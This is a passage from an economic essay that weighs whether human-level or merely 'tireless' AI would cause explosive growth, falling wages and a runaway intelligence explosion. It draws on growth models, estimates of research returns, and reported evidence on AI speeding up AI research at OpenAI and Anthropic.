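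Checking machines' work could be another bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a scenario in which firms use more and more machine labour without enough people to verify it, and bad work gradually damages the economy's capital. This is a serious risk with machines that lack judgement. A human-level machine could check an audit as well as an audit partner can, so people would remain a bottleneck only where laws or clients required a human check.

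Governments could also forbid machines to do certain jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such bans would hold everywhere for decades, because a country could gain so much by allowing what others ban. Britain once banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad until it repealed the bans in the 1840s.

Erdil and Besiroglu think that none of the objections they consider is likely to prevent explosive growth by itself, but they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys the models and calls their predictions for output "radically assumption-sensitive". The description is fair, because a tenfold change in one price makes the difference between growth of 33% and growth of 2.5%.

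### What happens to wages

Automation takes tasks away from workers, which lowers their pay. It also makes the economy richer, so people can invest in more capital, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh treat wages as the outcome of a race between these two effects and simulate four cases.

| Scenario | When machines can do every task | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Never; they take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
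| Baseline AGI | After 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | After 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Never; many hard tasks remain | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

With the values Korinek and Suh use, output in the baseline AGI case eventually grows by 18% a year, while wages fall to about 36% of their starting level. That growth rate depends on people in the model saving far more than they do now, eventually 56% of output. If they saved 25%, growth would be only 2.5% a year. High returns might encourage saving, and wealth might pass to people who save a lot, but more than doubling the saving rate is a strong assumption.

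In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo seems to contradict the prediction of a wage collapse. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and supplementary if it can. With enough computing, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and output grows in step with computing. A worker is then worth at most the computing needed to replace her. If $30,000 worth of computing a year could do an auditor's job, no firm would pay her more. But her wage wouldn't fall to zero, because computing that audits one firm can't be used elsewhere. As computing multiplies and wages stay under this limit, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

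Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so a competitive economy must pay them at least as much in total.

The two results are compatible because they start from different economies. In Restrepo's, workers initially produce everything with skill alone. In Korinek and Suh's, they begin with plenty of capital, and wages fall to exactly what people would produce without capital. Today's workers earn much of their pay by using capital that other people own. If the owners could earn more by having machines use it, workers in an AI-free zone would have to do without it or pay more for it, and the same is true of land. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails when other finite resources matter, although he expects AGI to increase the supply of some of them. His guarantee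 is therefore much weaker than it sounds. In Hanson's model, where adding more of every input brings diminishing returns, wages can fall with computer prices until they no longer cover subsistence.

Korinek and Suh find that wages could still rise with technology if machines also speed up technical progress, because even workers who are no longer scarce would produce more each year. A fixed supply of a resource such as minerals, however, pushes wages down. When Korinek and Suh give minerals a 10% weight in production, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual case.

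The pace of automation also matters to individual workers. If the software exists but computing is scarce, Restrepo expects firms to automate gradually, which gives workers such as auditors time to change tasks. If computing is plentiful and the software arrives suddenly, workers who can't switch tasks take a pay cut at once.

### Paying for a person

Some customers may insist on being served by a person. Hanson considers an economy in which work done only by humans keeps a 5% share of output, perhaps because human service confers status. Output then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, but wages rise with it instead of falling.

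Restrepo doubts that the human touch is beyond machines. He imagines a machine therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is always available, and he asks whether anyone would deny a sick child the best treatment because a machine provided it. This is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for a priest, a wedding singer or a footballer, because people pay partly for who does the job. No amount of computing could replace that, so Restrepo's ceiling on wages would not apply to those jobs.

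Human service could support a lot of people. If output rose a hundredfold and 5% of it were spent on human service, that spending would be five times today's entire output. American workers now receive about 53% of output, so the spending would be more than nine times their current total pay. But people's preference for human service might not last. Korinek and Suh mention the possibility of a robot priest that nobody could distinguish from a human one.

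Governments could instead reserve jobs for people. Korinek and Suh calculate the rate of automation that makes wages grow fastest and find that limiting automation to that rate reduces output only slightly at first. Eventually, the economy produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have without the limit.

### Who owns the machines

When nearly all income goes to capital, living standards depend on who owns it. Hanson notes that people could become much richer while wages collapsed, provided that humans as a group kept a fixed share of the capital, though this would do little to help those who own none. Korinek and Suh expect scarce computing to earn very high returns until the supply catches up, so its first owners could do exceptionally well.

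Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing its returns. Either would be affordable. If output rose tenfold and owners received 95% of it, a 10% tax on their income would raise 95% of today's output, nearly twice what American workers now earn. The tax would be harder to arrange for people in countries that own few of the machines. Aghion and colleagues conjecture that poorer countries might be unable to afford the most advanced systems and fall further behind.

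Workers would also have less power to demand a share. Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the economy he describes we "would not be missed". The owners of the machines would then lose little from a strike, so people without capital would have to rely on votes and rights they had secured earlier.

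## Would either kind of machine set off runaway growth in machine intelligence?

When machines make the economy grow by producing more machines, factories limit the pace. AI research could build on its own results much faster, because an improvement to a program can reach every running copy on the same day, including the copies looking for the next improvement.

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how runaway growth could happen in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Those machines could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

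Good's argument leaves out how much each machine improves on the last. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and the gains keep halving. Every machine improves on its designer, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. For growth to run away, the gains must not shrink like this, or they must come faster and faster.

### Chalmers's premises

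Chalmers tried to close the gap in 2010 with three premises: human-level AI will exist; if it does, AI more intelligent than any person will soon follow; and if that exists, AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse will soon follow. All three assume that nothing intervenes.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. If developers get there by training a large network, a larger network or better training should take them further. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but it offers no way to go beyond it. Copying a brain might not either, because the engineers could succeed without understanding what they had copied. Today's developers rely on training, which they have already extended many times, so this premise looks fairly safe.

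The third premise is much harder to defend. Chalmers supports it with a proportionality thesis, which holds that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can design another that is 10% better than itself, 73 steps give a thousandfold improvement. As evidence, Chalmers cites Turing, who designed a computer although, he thinks, the difference in ability between Turing and an average person, who designed nothing of importance, was small.

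Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that Chalmers expects afterwards. Turing designed a computer at the start of the field, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so his success is weak evidence that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Many of his contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

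Growth that looks explosive often stops. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026. It is now late 2026, and the population is about eight billion.

Thorstad thinks runaway growth is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. Physical limits slow progress, as they have with ever smaller transistors. A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. Ideas also become harder to find. For example, drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, but less than one in the 2000s.

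He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvements in performance, such as in chess ratings. This argument depends on the scale used to measure performance. Every 400 points on chess's Elo scale multiply a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The relevant quantity for an intelligence explosion is how much research a system can do, which neither ratings nor transistor counts measure.

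### Effort against difficulty

The objection about ideas is a good one, but its force depends on numbers. Better AI can supply more research effort, and progress speeds up if the extra effort more than makes up for the extra difficulty. A simple model makes this precise:

*g* = *R*ᵃ × *A*⁻ᵇ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, *g* is its growth rate and *R* is research effort. The exponent *a* is below 1 if people or programs working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) starts from the same equation.

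Suppose that software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same computers. If AI does all the research, *R* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A* raised to the power *a* − *b*. Progress accelerates only if *a* is greater than *b*.

If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.5, each doubling of quality takes 0.93 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the software is about a thousand times better after seven and a half years, and in the model its quality becomes infinite after 15. If *b* is 0.75 instead, each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last, so there is no explosion, and the thousandfold improvement takes about 17 years.

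Either outcome would be very different from research by people alone. If a constant number of people did the research and *b* were 0.75, each doubling would take 1.68 times as long as the last, and a thousandfold improvement would take about 260 years. AI that takes over its own development could therefore change the world a good deal without setting off an explosion.

One of Thorstad's examples of declining research productivity passes the test easily. He reports that the research needed to keep computer chips improving at the same rate rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, or a little over four doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, for a total of more than 21 doublings. In the model, this makes *a* about five times *b*. If the chip designers had been programs, and their number had grown in step with the chips, progress would have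 accelerated sharply. Building new factories would still have slowed it, which is why most arguments about an explosion now concern software.

Estimates for software are much closer to the dividing line. Tadepalli collects several, including one by Ege Erdil and colleagues, two by Ho and Whitfill, and one by Davidson and Houlden of the research organisation Forethought. All estimate the ratio of *a* to *b*, which has to exceed 1 for runaway growth.

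| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Tadepalli's own figure compares growth in efficiency with growth in effort. The amount of useful work a model can do with a given amount of computing has grown about 2.5-fold a year, slightly faster than the staff of leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold. Four of the five ranges include 1, so we can't tell from past data whether software is above or below 1.

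Thorstad adds that today's best algorithms may already be close to the best possible, in which case growth would stop whatever the ratio. They seem unlikely to be that close. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs, so a much more efficient way to learn exists.

### Ideas need experiments

A program might think of a thousand ways to train its successor, but testing them takes computing power. If computing power is fixed, extra researchers may soon have nothing useful to do.

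*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) measured how well researchers can replace computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have shifted heavily towards computing, and they did. The paper estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, at which an intelligence explosion could happen whenever *a* exceeds *b*.

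But the companies' best models were also growing, so a full-size experiment needed more computing power every year. When Whitfill and Wu counted full-size experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, more researchers are useless without more experiments. Runaway growth would then require ideas to become *easier* to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

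With only 27 observations, one for each company and year, the data are too thin to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that fraction to every company in every year. In the second calculation, this amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong.

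Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risks of AI, has suggested a compromise in which research speed is roughly labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing to the power 0.45. Kwa (2026) uses this formula in an analysis of research at Anthropic. If AI supplies the labour but computing is fixed, the condition for an explosion becomes 0.55*a* > *b*. The earlier example, with *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.5, no longer produces an explosion, because 0.55*a* is only 0.33.

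| How long each doubling takes compared with the last (*a* = 0.6) | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the research, and computing is no obstacle | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| AI does the research, with fixed computing and Greenblatt's weights | 1.13 | 1.34 |
| Research effort can't grow | 1.41 | 1.68 |

The last row applies to a constant number of human researchers. It also describes where AI researchers would end up if they could make no progress without more experiments.

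Greenblatt's weights also change Tadepalli's estimate. Kwa says computing power is now tripling every year. If that was also true of the period Tadepalli studied, total research effort grew faster than staff numbers suggest, and the ratio of *a* to *b* falls from 1.07 to about 0.95. If computing power is fixed from then on, the relevant figure is 0.55 times that, or 0.52, well short of an explosion. The weights are only an informed guess, but under them the estimate depends heavily on computing power.

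Computing power isn't fixed, and tripling it every year would by itself raise research effort by about 64% a year under Greenblatt's formula. Progress could keep accelerating for as long as investors paid for this growth, but its pace would depend partly on chip factories and power stations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a developer could know exactly how to build a better model and still lack the computing power or data to train it.

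### What a tireless machine could add

A tireless machine does the parts of research that somebody can specify. Suppose it does three-quarters of the work instantly and people must do the rest. Researchers who spent a quarter of their time on the remaining work can now spend all their time on it, so research goes at most four times faster. If the machine did nine-tenths of the work, the limit would be ten times, an example Thorstad uses to illustrate bottlenecks inside a program.

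Some of the extra effort would duplicate other work, so with *a* at 0.6, four times the effort makes software improve only 2.3 times as fast. This speedup also fades as ideas become harder to find. With *b* at 0.5, and no other growth in people or computers, progress would be back at its old speed once the software was about five times better. To keep progress above that speed, the machine would have to take over more and more of the remaining quarter.

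The limit of four assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of human work, but research may be more flexible. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa points out that if coding used to take half their time and every line of code required a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only have doubled their output.

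Either the rest of the work is more flexible, or much of the new code has little value. Kwa thinks both are possible. He has seen colleagues at METR use AI to write tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, and he thinks AI-written code may be longer than necessary. His central estimate is that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. This is his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

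Flexibility raises the limit considerably. At the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli assumes, unlimited machine work on three-quarters of the tasks could raise research effort up to 35-fold instead of fourfold.

How far machines can replace people in research depends on what people are still needed for. AI research is easier to check than an audit, because a test can show whether a new training method reduces a model's errors. A machine with poor judgement could therefore try everything and keep what works, but every test would cost money. Suppose that one idea in a hundred works and a proper test costs $1 million. A machine that picks ideas at random would spend an average of $100 million on each success, however many copies of it were running, while a researcher whose choices succeed one time in ten would spend $10 million.

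Judgement and computing power can therefore partly replace each other. Whitfill and Wu suggest that researchers might make up for scarce computing with better ideas, careful selection of experiments, and small trials whose results carry over to large ones. All of these take judgement. People who expect AI to have judgement can reasonably hope that labour will replace computing, while those who expect only tireless machines should expect computing power to run short quite soon.

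### When the human share keeps shrinking

Runaway growth can happen even if people still do some of the research. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some of the tasks, but their share shrinks as AI improves. Growth runs away if AI becomes more efficient fast enough at the tasks it already does and also takes over new tasks fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress. Taking over new tasks without becoming more efficient spreads the same computers across more work.

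Tadepalli estimates from recent trends that returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for new tasks. Both have to exceed 1 for runaway growth. When Tadepalli varied the inputs at random within plausible ranges, growth exploded in 49% of the simulations. The ranges only reflect how much published estimates differ, so 49% isn't the probability of an explosion. The greatest uncertainty was about efficiency. Growth exploded in 85% of the simulations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency gains, and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

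The estimate of 3.45 deserves more suspicion than it received in the simulations. It comes from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Under that assumption, each doubling of the horizon removes about 60% of the work still left to people. But agents fail some short tasks on every attempt, and METR's horizon is based mainly on tasks that a program can score. If the work left to people requires judgement, and not just more time, a longer horizon may remove very little of it. The view that machines will only ever be tireless therefore implies that 3.45 is far too high.

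### Research at OpenAI

OpenAI's own figures now offer a partial test. Its agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, but only a quarter of tasks that involve writing code to serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

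The agents' results don't quite fit the idea that machines do checkable work and leave judgement to people. Code for serving models can be checked for correctness and speed, but it was among the agents' worst subjects. Though tireless, they still failed three-quarters of such tasks, so they are a long way from doing everything that can be specified.

The ideas came mostly from people. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Earlier in the year, Help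 Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were contributing to every stage of research but still rarely did high-level planning.

A success rate doesn't measure how much agents speed up research, since researchers choose which tasks to hand over and have to find the mistakes in the results. OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answers were 40% of the people on their team and, in a separate question, 30% of the team's computing power, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

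If 60% of a team with agents is as productive as the full team without agents, the agents multiply the team's labour by about 1.7. Research then goes about 32% faster under Greenblatt's weights. The answer about computing power implies a gain of only 17%. These were replies to a hypothetical question, but they suggest a much smaller speedup than the companies' spending on agents might. The best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of an index of AI capabilities. Epoch AI's estimate for the period since late 2024 is 14 points a year, so the recent pace is about 17% faster. The two periods overlap, so the true acceleration may be somewhat greater.

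### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR found a much larger effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 people. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index the factor was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR.

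METR is confident that faster growth in computing for training did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up. On the index, that would mean AI had raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. Kwa had reached a similar figure in July by a different method. If eight times as much code makes researchers 2.8 times as productive, Greenblatt's formula implies that research as a whole becomes 1.8 times as fast. Both estimates are so uncertain that they may agree only by chance.

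Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and making one person faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and thezvi quotes METR as saying that most of the evidence it had found most informative had been removed. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would help other companies speed up too.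 That motive is reasonable, but the cuts mean readers must largely take METR's word for the doubling.

METR saw no shortage of ideas, computing or data that would stop progress within the next 12 months. If that is right, Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic result doesn't apply to Anthropic today. However, METR changed its view of these bottlenecks several times during the investigation and is not confident in its latest one.

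A doubling would be expected early in an explosion, but a tireless machine could also easily produce one. With *a* at 0.6, a machine that did about 60% of the research work instantly would raise the pace by a factor of 1.7, and the pace would then start to fall unless the machine took over more. METR heard that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, and McCandlish said in summary that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. METR also saw signs that AI would soon make larger contributions without help.

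Another weakness of the index as evidence of an explosion is that it measures tasks that are easy to check. It could therefore rise faster and faster while the models hardly improved at choosing research directions. That kind of acceleration stalls in Tadepalli's model.

### Benchmarks and messy work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam extends his doubts about benchmarks to forecasts of an imminent intelligence explosion. He finds that agents at OpenAI and Google reliably handle tasks of no more than 16 minutes. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, implied that agents would by now reliably handle tasks more than 100 times as long.

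As Naam says, a hundredfold gap is smaller than it sounds when a quantity grows exponentially, because seven doublings would close it. Those doublings would take about two and a half years if task length doubled every 131 days, the rate METR has measured since 2023. But Naam finds that the gap is widening. Between June and October, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents could do reliably grew much more slowly than the scenario or METR's trend predicted.

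He also offers other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration. The company started behind its rivals, and it is easier to catch up than to lead. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the improvement, but they leave open how much was due to AI. METR ruled out computing for training as an explanation, but staff and money for experiments might still have mattered.

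thezvi reads the same autumn's evidence the opposite way. The measured acceleration at Anthropic is several months *ahead* of *AI 2027*, and a simple extrapolation would put AI that develops its own successors less than a year away. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data has Claude leading the company's research by the middle of 2027.

Both measurements could be right. Naam counts jobs that an agent finishes reliably on its own, while METR counts how fast a company's models improve when people use agents. A company can gain a lot from an agent that fails half the time if its researchers notice the failures quickly and the wasted computing costs little. Naam's measure is more relevant to runaway growth, because nobody would have time to check the agents' work. An agent that needs a person every 16 minutes can speed up research but can't replace that person.

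### What an explosion needs

Runaway improvement in software would need machines that can choose what to try, find efficient ways to test it, notice when a result is wrong and decide what goes into the next model. The human share of this work would have to keep shrinking as the software improved. The machines' ability to find improvements would also have to grow faster than the difficulty of finding them, with whatever computers they had.

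By definition, a merely tireless machine can't choose research directions or judge results well, so the need for people to do both would always limit progress. It could speed up progress greatly once, perhaps for several years if companies kept buying computers, but it wouldn't set off runaway growth. An AI that could choose directions and judge results as well as people do would no longer be merely tireless.

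A human-level machine would have the abilities needed for runaway growth, since people do AI research. It might still fail to cause it, either because *b* is larger than *a* or because there is too little computing power. Ordinary competence might also not be enough. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A million copies of an average researcher might not outdo him either, though copies that learned from their results and shared what they learned would soon be better than average.

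But an explosion doesn't require a human-level machine. AI research doesn't involve auditing tasks such as counting stock in a warehouse or questioning evasive finance directors. Good's argument starts with a machine that surpasses people at everything, but it relies only on the machine's ability to design machines. Chalmers saw that his own argument would also work for some capacity narrower than intelligence. An uneven machine that was excellent at AI research could therefore start an explosion even if it still couldn't audit the wholesaler. Difficulty retaining what it learns on the job would also hold it back less than in most jobs, because each new model can learn in training what its predecessors discovered.

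Whether such a machine is close depends on which research tasks people still have to do, and how quickly that list is shrinking. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the time its staff spend on each, and rated how far AI has automated them. It has published only the totals.
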